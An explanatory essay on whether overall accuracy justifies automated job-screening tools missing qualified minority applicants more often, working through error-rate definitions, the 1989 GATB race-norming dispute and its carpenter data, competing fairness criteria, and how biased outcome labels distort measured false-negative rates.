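# Whether accuracy justifies missing more qualified minority candidates in automated job screening

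## How screening tools miss qualified people, and the argument that this is acceptable

Automated job screening uses software to score, rank or filter applicants before an employer decides whom to interview. Employers have adopted it largely because they receive so many applications. Recruiters now handle about 291 applications for each hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby reported by Axios (2026). Every screening tool rejects some people who could have done the job. These tools often reject a larger share of qualified minority applicants than of qualified majority applicants. One defence of that difference is that it is a by-product of making a model as accurate as possible across all applicants.

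"Qualified" here means that an applicant would meet a stated standard of job performance, or of whatever outcome is used as a proxy for it. A qualified applicant whom the tool rejects is a false negative, or missed candidate.

### From application to offer

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides hiring into sourcing (attracting applicants), screening (cutting the pool down), selection (interviews, checks and the offer) and evaluation of the people hired. Employers miss qualified candidates mainly at screening. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical process in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant sends a CV or answers a chatbot's questions, and the employer's system checks the application for certain words, skills or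 qualifications and scores it. Applicants with high scores may get an interview with the hiring manager, while those below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has read their application.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants play 12 or 16 short online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random profiles in its own database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", which was the result for 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat this result as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all.

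Such a rejection becomes final because of how people use the scores, not because of anything in the software. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers for its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*, and most thought their tools merely supported human decisions. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who could see every candidate's answers beside a red, amber or green score. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrated on the greens and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts this as a solely automated decision.

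Surveys disagree about how common this is. O'Bannon, in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, reports that 65% of 1,000 US hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before human review. In another US survey, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% said AI could advance or reject people with limited human review, though a further 19% said it screened out some candidates under rules that humans had set. Companies that sell résumé services ran both surveys, and the questions differ too much for either figure to resolve the disagreement. The ICO's evidence is narrower but more relevant, because it concerns what managers did with low scores. The number of applications also matters. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which employers with fewer applications to handle still shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants from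 the bottom half of the ranking.

Later stages of hiring can catch an unqualified person whom the tool let through, but not a qualified person it rejected, because nobody interviews that person. UK applicants can ask for a human to review an automated rejection, but to use that right they have to know the decision was automated. The ICO found in *Key findings* that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too general to tell them.

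### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Each applicant is either qualified or not, and the tool either passes or rejects each one.

| | Tool passes | Tool rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a missed candidate |
| Unqualified | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

With the letters standing for the number of people in each cell, the basic quantities are:

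- False-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN)
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Pass rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
- Overall accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), counted over applicants from every group together

A screening tool can have high overall accuracy and still miss many qualified minority applicants. The false-negative rate is calculated from qualified applicants only, while overall accuracy counts everyone, and most applicants for most jobs are neither qualified nor in a minority group. Suppose, hypothetically, that 900 majority and 100 minority applicants apply, and 30% of each group is qualified. A tool that rejected all 30 qualified minority applicants but classified everyone else correctly would still be 97% accurate.

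| | Majority (900) | Minority (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed | 216 | 18 |
| Qualified, rejected | 54 | 12 |
| Unqualified, passed | 63 | 7 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 567 | 63 |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Pass rate | 31% | 25% |

The tool misses qualified minority applicants twice as often as qualified majority applicants. It judges 864 of 1,000 applicants correctly, for an overall accuracy of 86.4%. If it had missed qualified minority applicants at the majority's rate, six more of them would have gone through and accuracy would have been 87.0%. A tool that rejected all 100 minority applicants unread would still be 85.3% accurate. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) makes the related point that, in models fitted to limited data, a small overall loss can conceal a larger shift in who bears the errors.

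### Why a small group adds little to the average

A vendor builds a model from past examples, each pairing a person's features (game play, answers, words on a CV) with an outcome label, the recorded result that the model is to predict, such as a hire or a performance rating. A loss function turns each prediction into a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training then adjusts the model to make the average of those numbers as low as possible. With two groups, A and B, that average splits into two parts:

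average loss = (share of examples from A × average loss in A) + (share from B × average loss in B)

Suppose a training set has 900 majority examples and 100 minority examples, and a change to the model would cut the minority's average loss by 0.08 but raise the majority's by 0.01. Weighted by group size, the decrease is 0.008 and the increase is 0.009, so the overall average loss would rise and training doesn't make the change. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls the result representation disparity, meaning a low average loss alongside a high loss in a small group, as when a speech recogniser works well for most users and badly for people with minority accents.

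This matters only where the answers that predict good work differ between the groups. If the same answers predict it equally well in both, the model can learn most of what it needs to know about the minority from the majority's examples. Its predictions can still be worse for the minority, because fewer examples generally mean worse predictions, and there is always proportionately less data about minorities, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *How big data is unfair*. But neither mechanism determines whether the model will reject too many of the minority's qualified members or pass too many of its unqualified ones.

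Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, found a case where the errors did disadvantage able members of the small group, though in schools rather than in hiring. They trained a model to grade eighth-grade science answers from a Californian state test. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. On all five questions, the gap in top scores between these students and the others was wider in the model's grades than in the human grades, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. They attribute this to the model treating the phrasing of fluent students as a sign of knowledge. The effect is fairly small, and it can't be used to estimate the size of the problem in a hiring tool.

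### The accuracy argument

The argument is older than machine learning; a version of it ran through the American dispute over the General Aptitude Test Battery, a government employment test. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. No predictor of job performance is perfect, so any tool that rejects applicants will reject some qualified ones.
2. The right aim for a screening tool is overall accuracy: as few mistakes as possible, with every applicant counting equally.
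3. A tool built to that aim may miss qualified people more often in one group than in another, without anyone intending it.
4. Closing the gap would make the tool less accurate.
5. The cost of that lost accuracy outweighs the harm to the people whom the tool misses.

Therefore the unequal misses are acceptable.

*The Importance of Selection Decisions*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, treats the difficulty of predicting human behaviour as a basic fact of hiring, and few people would dispute it. Even a perfect predictor would miss people where places are scarce. If 2,000 applicants are qualified and the employer can interview 500, at least 1,500 qualified people will not get an interview. But a tool barely better than a coin toss is also imperfect, so an employer defending a particular tool has to show that it predicts performance, and does so about as well as anything else the employer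 could reasonably use. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the pymetrics games predicted performance.

Overall accuracy is a stranger aim than it sounds. If 5% of applicants are qualified, a tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, which few employers do. Joel on Software's *The Guerrilla Guide to Interviewing (version 3.0)* (2006), a widely read guide to hiring programmers, holds that turning down a good candidate is far better than taking on a bad one. A defender can absorb this by aiming at the lowest total cost instead. Let p be the probability that an applicant is qualified. Passing the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false negative. Passing is cheaper whenever

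p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, the threshold is 0.5, and minimising the weighted errors is the same as maximising accuracy. If a false positive is weighted four times as heavily as a false negative, the threshold rises to 0.8. In both cases, the same threshold applies to every group. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto (2026) credit this theorem to Corbett-Davies and colleagues and add that it applies only if one accepts this way of weighting errors.

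This aim applies to a real tool only if its scores are true probabilities in every group and the harm assigned to each kind of error fits the decision being made. The second condition is easy to get wrong. The *Guerrilla Guide* is about whom to hire, where a mistake can take months to undo, but a false positive at a first screen leads only to an extra interview. The employer must also show that the outcome label measures good work. The pymetrics models learned to distinguish current employees from random profiles, and a model can do that very accurately without being much use for predicting who would be good at the job.

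An employer who defends the gap as unintended has to show where it comes from. Barocas and Selbst (2016) point out in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers from its data, even if whoever builds it has none. If past managers underrated minority staff, a model trained on their ratings will underrate minority candidates too, and still look accurate. The gap then comes from the biased ratings, and the pursuit of accuracy does not excuse it. The employer would need to rule out this cause, as well as its own choices of features, training examples and threshold.

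The claim that closing the gap reduces accuracy has to be tested for each tool and its alternatives. It is most plausible when the score is fixed and already as informative as it can be. In the invented example, suppose a lower threshold for minority applicants passed 15 more of them, six qualified and nine not. The false-negative rates would then match, and overall accuracy would fall from 86.4% to 86.1%. A different model may close the gap without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues added 20 synthetic top-scoring answers in the style of English learners to each training set. The model's excess gap in average scores almost vanished on one question, and accuracy barely changed on any of the five. The method did not always work, and the gap in top scores grew slightly on one question. Still, an employer who has tried only one model cannot know how much accuracy it would lose by closing the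 gap.

To apply the last premise, we have to convert three tenths of a point of accuracy into something like nine wasted interviews, then compare that with six qualified people who never got an interview. The harm to those six may extend beyond a single job. Pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for later applications within 330 days, and 42 of its models screened for more than one company. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how many of those people were qualified, and in their simulation every applicant would have passed at least one model. Still, counting each miss as one lost interview probably understates the harm.

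### Three senses of "justified"

In the conclusion, "acceptable" could mean good for the employer, fair to applicants, or lawful, and a gap can meet any combination of these standards.

Whether the gap benefits the employer depends on what the tool saves and on the quality of the people it passes. Employers told the ICO that automation brought faster hiring and better retention. When each opening draws hundreds of applications, an employer that misses a qualified candidate loses only the difference in quality between that person and whoever it hired, which may be close to nothing. It can therefore tolerate a very high false-negative rate, in any group, without noticeable loss.

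Judging whether screening is fair to applicants means considering who bears its mistakes. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) propose that qualified people should have the same chance of passing whatever their group. They say this shifts the burden of poor classification from disadvantaged groups to the decision maker, who can do something about it. Philosophers have questioned whether equal error rates measure fairness at all. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, makes this objection about false positives.

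Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others can be illegal even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, unless the employer can justify it. In the UK, the ICO's guidance *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* gives the example of a call centre whose screening software discriminates against applicants. The ICO treats this as an unfair use of the applicants' information and holds the employer responsible even if the discrimination was unintentional.

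## Choosing which error rate to compare

The same screening results can make a tool look unfair to minority applicants, unfair to majority applicants, or about equally accurate for both, because each error rate divides the tool's mistakes by a different total. Anyone who defends or criticizes a gap therefore has to say which rate they mean and why they chose it. American psychologists debated this choice in the 1970s and again around 1990, when part of the debate concerned the records of 136 carpenters.

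### One test and 136 carpenters

Public employment offices in the United States gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) before referring them to employers. Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, which puts the average Black applicant at roughly the 16th percentile of white scores. According to Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), the US Employment Service began in the early 1980s to rank applicants only against others of the same racial group, which removed the difference. The Justice Department regarded this as discrimination against white applicants and threatened to sue. In 1986 the two agencies agreed to let a committee of the National Academy of Sciences examine both the test and the scoring.

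The committee's report was published as the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989). Its chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* analyzes a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who already had the job. The carpenters took the test, and their supervisors rated their work. The committee then set a cutoff on each scale, which it admitted was arbitrary, to separate passes from fails and good workers from poor ones. A good worker here corresponds to a qualified applicant, assuming the supervisors' ratings were sound.

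| | White, failed | White, passed | Black, failed | Black, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor workers | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

These eight numbers yield at least five comparisons.

| Comparison | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed (false-negative rate) | 11 of 71, 15% | 8 of 16, 50% |
| Poor workers who passed (false-positive rate) | 9 of 20, 45% | 5 of 29, 17% |
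| Everyone the test classified correctly (accuracy) | 71 of 91, 78% | 32 of 45, 71% |
| Passers who were good workers | 60 of 69, 87% | 8 of 13, 62% |
| Failers who were good workers | 11 of 22, 50% | 8 of 32, 25% |

Half of the good Black carpenters failed the test, compared with 15% of the good white ones, so by false-negative rates it was much harder on good Black workers. White carpenters who were poor performers were also more likely to pass than their Black counterparts. But 38% of the Black carpenters who passed were poor performers, compared with 13% of the white ones, and the committee took this to mean that the test overrated Black carpenters and was unfair to white ones. Among those who failed, a white carpenter was twice as likely as a Black one to be a good worker. The committee called the accuracy figures for the two groups reasonably similar.

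All of these figures are correct. The eight good Black carpenters who failed are half of the good Black carpenters and a quarter of the Black carpenters who failed. The samples are small, though, so if one more or one fewer good Black carpenter had failed, the false-negative rate would change by six percentage points.

Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law studied GATB data for 47 jobs and found that, as with the carpenters, the test would have kept out a much larger share of successful Black workers than of other successful workers. He concluded that it systematically underpredicted Black performance. The committee accepted the pattern but rejected the inference, because a test underpredicts a group's performance only if its members do better than their scores predict, and the share of good workers who fail doesn't measure that. The GATB evidence leaned slightly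 toward overprediction of Black performance.

### From Cleary to Hardt

Psychologists began defining test fairness soon after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the history of these definitions. In 1968, T. Anne Cleary called a test biased for members of a group if its predictions for them were consistently too high or too low. She compared admission test scores with grades at three colleges and found little sign of such bias. Larger studies later found that the same admission test overpredicted the grades of Black students.

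The modern rule closest to Cleary's is calibration, which requires that people with the same score be qualified equally often, whatever their group. Comparing everyone who passed is a different check. If most white passers score far above the cutoff and most Black passers score just above it, more of the white passers will turn out to be good workers, even if equal scores mean the same thing in both groups. The committee concluded from the carpenters' 87% and 62% that the test overpredicted Black performance, but those figures alone don't prove it. The committee had better evidence from 72 GATB studies, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers, in which Black workers did slightly less well on average than white workers with the same score. It was reluctant to rely on this evidence because the samples were small and the supervisors might have been biased.

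Robert Thorndike proposed a different rule in 1971, that the number of people who pass from each group should be proportional to the number who can do the job. Among the carpenters, 69 white workers passed and 71 were good, a ratio of 0.97. For Black workers the ratio was 13 to 16, or 0.81, so the test appears moderately unfair to Black workers. But the unfairness disappears if we apply the same rule to fails. The test failed 22 white workers when 20 were poor, and 32 Black workers when 29 were poor, and both ratios are 1.10. *Definition and measurement of selection bias* (2006) traces this inconsistency to the use of ratios and proposes differences instead. The pass rate was 2 percentage points below the share of good workers for white carpenters and 7 points below it for Black carpenters. Comparing the fail rate with the share of poor workers gives gaps of the same size.

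Also in 1971, Richard Darlington put the competing rules into a common form. Let A stand for group, R for test score and Y for job performance, and let ρ be the correlation between two of them. The correlation between score and performance, ρ(RY), is the test's validity. Each rule then allows a different correlation between group and score:

- Cleary's rule: ρ(AR) = ρ(AY) / ρ(RY)
- Thorndike's rule: ρ(AR) = ρ(AY)
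- A third rule, on which group has no bearing on the score once performance is known: ρ(AR) = ρ(AY) × ρ(RY)

If group and performance have a correlation of 0.2 and the test has a validity of 0.5, Cleary's rule requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score, Thorndike's requires 0.2, and the third requires 0.1. The three agree only if the test is perfect or if group and performance are unrelated. A weaker test increases the disagreement, because Cleary's rule then requires a larger group difference in scores and the third rule a smaller one. Darlington suggested abandoning the search for a neutral definition. Instead, an institution should decide how much performance it would trade for selecting more people from a given group, and build that number into the selection.

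Nancy Cole's 1973 rule is the most relevant to missed candidates. In *Bias in Selection*, Cole proposed that people who could succeed should have the same probability of selection whichever group they belong to, which means that false-negative rates should be equal across groups. She called this the equal opportunity model and compared it with the alternatives in hypothetical cases, each with 100 minority applicants, 400 majority applicants and 100 places. In one case, the test predicted equally well for both groups, but the minority had lower average scores and lower average performance.

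| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Cole's rule selected 32% of the people in each group who would have succeeded. In another case, the test predicted poorly for the minority, and selecting on predicted performance admitted no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could have succeeded. Cole thought applicants should not be disadvantaged because the institution had failed to find a good predictor. In the worst case for the institution, her rule lowered the share of selected people who succeeded from 88% to 81%.

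Hutchinson and Mitchell find that Cole's rule is identical to the equal opportunity criterion that Hardt and colleagues published in 2016. Cole also anticipated their view of who should bear the burden of poor prediction. Hardt and colleagues contrast the criterion with a rule of equal pass rates. A tool that judged everyone correctly would always satisfy equal opportunity, but it would break the rule of equal pass rates wherever the groups' base rates differed. They define a stricter version, equalized odds, which also requires equal false-positive rates.

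### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The conflict follows from Bayes' rule. Odds are the number of qualified people divided by the number of unqualified people. Within any group, for any test result s,

odds of being qualified given s = odds in the whole group × (share of the qualified who get s / share of the unqualified who get s)

Suppose two groups have equal error rates at every threshold. Qualified people then have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do unqualified people, which makes the last bracket the same for both. If the base rates differ, the odds in the whole group differ, and so the left-hand side must differ too. The same score then means a higher chance of being qualified in one group than in the other, so calibration fails. The only exception is when the bracket is zero or infinite for every score, which happens when no qualified person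 shares a score with an unqualified one and prediction is therefore perfect.

Among white carpenters, the odds of being a good worker were 71 to 20, or 3.55. Good white carpenters passed 85% of the time and poor ones 45%, so the bracket for a pass is about 1.88. Multiplying 3.55 by 1.88 gives odds of 6.67, or the 87% in the table. If the test had the same error rates for Black carpenters, whose starting odds are 16 to 29, or 0.55, multiplying by 1.88 would give odds of 1.04. Only 51% of the Black carpenters who passed would be good workers. Equal error rates would therefore make a pass mean something quite different in each group.

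People sometimes read this result too broadly. A calibrated score can have equal error rates at one particular threshold if the scores happen to be distributed that way. Calibration is also compatible with equal opportunity, which does not require equal false-positive rates, as long as the employer may set a different threshold for each group. The scores stay calibrated, but two applicants with the same score can then be treated differently because they belong to different groups.

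Hardt and colleagues report that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result in 2016, and Darlington had proved his version 45 years earlier. Heesen and Romeijn describe a related finding by Borsboom and colleagues (2008) about ability itself rather than job ratings. A test may give people of equal ability the same chance of selection, whatever their group, and still not meet a second requirement of fair selection. Unequal false-negative rates alone are therefore not evidence that a test measures one group worse than another.

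### The committee's adjustment

The National Academies committee chose which error rate to compare partly for moral reasons. It said that low scorers of any race were more likely to be wrongly rejected, and that nothing in the test singled out Black workers. But Black workers were more often low scorers, so they were wrongly rejected more often. The committee believed that fair use of a test requires, at the least, that its shortcomings not weigh more heavily on groups already burdened by past and present discrimination.

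It then calculated how large a correction was needed. Suppose Black applicants average m standard deviations below white applicants on the test, and the test predicts job performance equally well for both groups, with validity r. The test gap then predicts a gap of only rm in job performance. If a Black worker and a white worker do the job equally well, the Black worker is further above his own group's average performance, by rm. Because score and performance are correlated at r, that extra distance raises his expected score by r²m. This offsets only part of the gap of m in average scores, so his expected score is still (1 − r²)m below the white worker's.

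The committee proposed adding that amount back to each minority score, which leaves r² of the original gap, where r is the test's validity. The GATB's average validity was about 0.3, so r² is 0.09 and the adjustment would remove about 91% of the gap. The correction shrinks as validity rises, from the whole gap for a worthless test to nothing for a perfect one. At the GATB's validity, the result was almost the same as the Employment Service's existing practice of ranking people within their own group. The committee slightly preferred within-group ranking because it was simpler.

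The committee estimated that adjusting the scores would reduce accuracy only slightly. If an office referred 20% of majority applicants, it would refer about 4% of minority applicants using raw scores and 19% using adjusted scores. The adjustment would lower the correlation between score and performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or by roughly twice as much if the test overpredicted Black workers' performance. The committee called the harm done by raw scores out of all proportion to the gain in productivity. But it added that such a drop, though trivial when an employer picks one candidate in three, makes a much larger difference to the quality of the people hired when there are 10 or 20 viable candidates for every opening. This qualification matters more today than it did in 1989.

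### Gottfredson's reply

Five years later, Gottfredson objected that the committee had counted the good Black workers who would gain but not the poor ones who would also gain. She redid the calculation for carpenters. In that study, the gap between white and Black scores was about 1.25 standard deviations. She raised all the Black scores by 1.05 standard deviations, the adjustment the committee's formula gives at a validity of 0.4, and left the white scores unchanged. She then estimated how many people would move above the cutoff.

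| Black carpenters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good, passed | 8 | 14 |
| Good, failed | 8 | 2 |
| Poor, passed | 5 | 17 |
| Poor, failed | 24 | 12 |

The adjustment lets six more good Black workers and 12 more poor ones pass. The false-negative rate for Black carpenters falls from 50% to 13%, about level with the white rate, but their false-positive rate rises from 17% to 59%. The test now classifies only 58% of Black carpenters correctly, down from 71%, and accuracy over all 136 carpenters falls from 76% to 71%. If an employer hired everyone who passed, 55% of the Black hires would be poor workers, against 13% of the white hires. Black workers would be 31 of the 100 people hired and 17 of the 26 poor performers. Gottfredson worried that race would then become a visible marker of poor work.

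These consequences depend on treating a pass as a job offer, but under the GATB system a pass meant a referral. In the committee's illustration, an employer asks to see 20 people for 10 openings. Some of the 12 extra poor workers would have been rejected at the next stage. The share of Black carpenters counted as good, 36%, also depends on the arbitrary cutoff the committee set for supervisors' ratings. With a lower rating cutoff, more of the people who gained from the adjustment would have counted as good.

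Still, the counts undermine one possible defence of the committee, that the adjustment is worthwhile if missing a good worker is more than twice as bad as passing a poor one. An employer who believed that would do better to start with the white carpenters who failed. Passing all 22 of them would bring in one poor worker for each good one, while the adjustment brings in two. No single weighting of the two errors, applied to everybody, would justify raising only the Black scores. Defending the adjustment therefore requires a reason to care about the gap between the groups, and Gottfredson was right that the committee's position means giving less weight to a poor Black worker who passes than to a poor white one. She wanted any such weighting stated openly, with a value for each of the four outcomes in each group, and she thought the committee had instead presented a political choice as a technical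 finding.

She had several further complaints:

- **The standard itself.** Any unbiased but imperfect test will fail the committee's standard when groups differ in their scores, so only a test biased in favour of the lower-scoring group can pass it. This is correct if "unbiased" means what Cleary meant. It is the incompatibility result again, and someone who starts from Cole's rule can run it in the other direction.
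- **A remedy that does not fit.** Low scorers of every race suffer from prediction error, yet the adjustment goes to every Black and Hispanic applicant and to nobody else. She added that it mostly helps high-scoring Black applicants rather than the ones wrongly rejected. The first half is a strong objection. The second half sits badly with her own table, where six of the eight wrongly rejected carpenters pass.
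- **Validity.** She argued that the committee had underestimated how well the test predicts, partly because it made no correction for the narrower range of scores among the workers it studied than among applicants. A higher validity would shrink the adjustment, though slowly. Even at 0.5 it would still remove 75% of the gap.
- **The people displaced.** For each applicant referred because of an adjustment, a higher-scoring white or Asian applicant is not, and the committee had left that person's interests out of its calculations.

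Her most interesting objection is that "good" covers everyone from the barely adequate to the outstanding, and that good white workers tend to outperform good Black ones. This could make false-negative rates differ even when equally good workers have the same chance of passing in both groups. Suppose a test passes 60% of adequate workers and 90% of excellent ones, whatever their group. If half of the qualified majority workers are excellent, 25% of them fail. If only a fifth of the qualified minority workers are excellent, 34% of them fail. An employer can check for this by comparing people within narrower bands of performance.

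The objection is stronger against the carpenter table than against the committee's formula. The committee defined fairness as both groups having the same distribution of scores at each level of performance, not just among everyone above a performance cutoff. Under its assumptions, with a validity of 0.3 and a test gap of one standard deviation, Black workers score on average 0.91 standard deviations below white workers at every level of performance.

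### The objections of 1976

Gottfredson also held that critics had discredited the committee's standard long before the committee adopted it, and she cited two papers from 1976. In one, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued that the rival definitions of fairness express rival ethical positions, so no statistical argument can settle which is right. One position is to use whatever predicts best, including race; another is to use the best predictors but never race; and a third is to give each group a fair share of the places. Cole's rule usually forces an employer to apply different thresholds to different groups, so anyone who holds the second position will reject it. Hunter and Schmidt also pointed out that researchers rarely observe ability itself and instead rely on some later measure, such as college grades. A rule that conditions on "people who can succeed" will reflect any flaws in that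 measure.

The other paper, by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, criticised the internal logic of the group rules. Each rule about qualified people has a counterpart about unqualified people. If good workers should have equal chances of passing, then presumably bad workers should have equal chances of failing, but an adjustment that achieves the first often upsets the second. In Gottfredson's figures, for example, poorly performing Black carpenters pass more often than poorly performing white ones after the adjustment. Petersen and Novick concluded that institutions should abandon the group rules and maximise expected utility, with explicit values for each outcome.

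They were wrong to claim that two groups can have equal error rates for both good and poor workers only when their base rates are equal, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out. A tool can fail 15% of good workers and pass 45% of poor ones in each of two groups with quite different base rates, as in the calculation for the carpenters above. Equalizing both rates is still difficult in practice, because with one score and one cutoff for each group, an employer who sets the false-negative rate also sets the false-positive rate.

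The mirror-image argument also holds only if the two kinds of error matter in the same way, and in hiring they do not. Rejecting a good worker denies her a chance at a job she could have done, while passing a poor worker harms the employer or another applicant but not, at that stage, the worker. It seems reasonable to insist on equal treatment for the first kind of error without insisting on it for the second. This is a moral judgement, as Hunter and Schmidt would have said, but it is still coherent.

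In *The case for fairness*, Wigdor and Hartigan (1990) defended the report they had edited. Other members of the National Academies committee also published replies, which Gottfredson thought changed few minds. The committee had already answered several of her points in the 1989 chapter. It had written that psychometrics alone could not settle fair use of the test, which answers the charge that it hid a value judgement. Elsewhere in the report, however, it spoke of "scientific grounds" for the adjustment, and Gottfredson had reason to quote that against it. It had also acknowledged that rankings by raw score were fair in Cleary's sense and gave the highest expected performance. For the people displaced, it offered the compromise of referring everyone who would qualify on either raw or adjusted scores. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would see six, and no white applicant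 would lose a referral. The employer would have more people to interview, and each of the original four would face more competition. Congress ended the practical side of the dispute in 1991 by banning score adjustments based on race, but the ban did not settle which error rate to compare.

### Who was wrongly rejected?

If the complaint is that a tool rejects people who could do the job, the false-negative rate is the most direct measure, because it covers only those people. It is also unaffected by irrelevant changes, such as more poor workers taking the test. Suppose another 32 Black carpenters, all poor workers, had taken the test and failed. Accuracy for Black carpenters would have risen from 71% to 83%, overtaking the white figure, and the share of failed Black carpenters who were good workers would have halved, from 25% to 12.5%. But the same eight good workers would still have failed,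 and the false-negative rate would still be 50%.

An employer with time to reread a few rejected applications can sensibly use the share of rejected people who were qualified to choose which ones. Rereading will turn up more qualified people per application in the group where that share is highest, which among the carpenters is the white applicants. But the share is a poor measure of fairness to qualified workers, because it falls, and so looks better, whenever more unqualified members of a group apply.

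An employer can judge the candidates a screening tool passes by the share who turn out well, but that share contains no information about the candidates the tool rejects. A tool that rejected every good Black carpenter except one, and passed no poor ones, would have a perfect record on this measure.

A calibration check can show that a tool underrates minority applicants. If those who score 0.4 do better on the job than majority applicants with the same score, some have lost out to people with worse prospects. This is a serious finding, and even Gottfredson's side of the dispute would accept it as bias. But a calibrated tool can still reject every qualified minority applicant. A tool that ignored the test and gave each white carpenter a score of 0.78 and each Black carpenter a score of 0.36, the share of good workers in each group, would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, it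 would pass every white carpenter and reject every Black one. It would be 74% accurate, against 76% for the real test, but its false-negative rate would be zero for white carpenters and 100% for Black carpenters.

The false-negative rate also has weaknesses. It depends on where someone drew the line between good and poor work, and on whether the ratings used to draw it were fair. Comparing two groups' rates as a ratio is also misleading when a tool passes very few people. Under the committee's assumptions, among workers who do the job equally well, a lenient cutoff that fails 20% of white workers fails 54% of Black workers, nearly three times the rate. A harsh cutoff might fail 90% and 99%, which look almost equal, but a white worker is then about eight times as likely to pass. For a selective tool, it is better to compare the pass rates of qualified workers, which are 100% minus the false-negative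 rates.

A more serious limitation is that calculating the rate requires knowing how rejected people would have performed. The committee could calculate it only because all 136 carpenters, including the 54 who failed the test, were already doing the job.

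## Estimating how many qualified candidates were rejected

An employer has no performance records for the applicants it rejects. To estimate how many of them were qualified, it has to choose a recorded outcome to stand for "qualified" and then make assumptions about people who have no recorded outcome.

### Choosing the outcome label

| Outcome label | Who has one | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
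| Recruiter approval | Every applicant | Whether the recruiter was right |
| Offer | Applicants who had an interview | How well the person would have worked |
| Hire | Applicants who had an interview | How well the person would have worked, and the merits of anyone who declined an offer |
| Performance rating | Employees | Work that the manager overlooks or misjudges |
| Retention | Employees | How good the work was, and why people left |

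Recruiter approval is the easiest label to collect but the least useful here, because good applicants whom recruiters overlooked don't count as missed candidates. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes another common shortcut, which is to label applicants by whether the firm hired them and record everyone it never interviewed as a failure. This assumes recruiters were right about everyone they turned down. Using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company, Li and colleagues labelled only the applicants who were interviewed, by whether they received and accepted an offer. This label still treats someone who turned the firm down for a better job as unqualified, so they repeated much of the analysis using offers alone.

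Ratings and retention are closer to the work itself, but they exist only for people who were hired. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about a tenth of those, or one applicant in 200. Both labels can also be biased. Fabris and colleagues report that stereotypes can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees, and that minority staff may be at a disadvantage when ratings depend on a personal relationship with the manager. Retention depends partly on the commute, and past discrimination has influenced where people live.

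A biased label can hide missed candidates. Suppose an employer interviews every applicant to check its screening tool. Among minority applicants, 100 would do good work and the tool passes 50 of them, so the true false-negative rate is 50%. The interviewers underrate this group, recognising 40 of the 50 good applicants the tool passed but only 20 of the 50 it rejected, perhaps because the tool was trained on their past decisions. The measured false-negative rate is then 20 out of 60, or 33%. It would still have been 50% if the interviewers had overlooked the same share of good applicants among those passed and those rejected. The measured rate is too low because the tool and the label share the same errors, which is likely whenever an employer tests a tool against the kind of label used to train it.

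A biased label can also count poor workers as missed candidates. Suppose 100 majority applicants would do good work, and the tool passes 80 of them. The interviewers rate all 100 as good, but they also give that rating to 20 poor workers whom the tool rejected, because they like them. The measured false-negative rate is then 40 out of 120, again 33%, when the true rate is 20%. The measured rates for the two groups are now equal, although the true rates differ by 30 percentage points.

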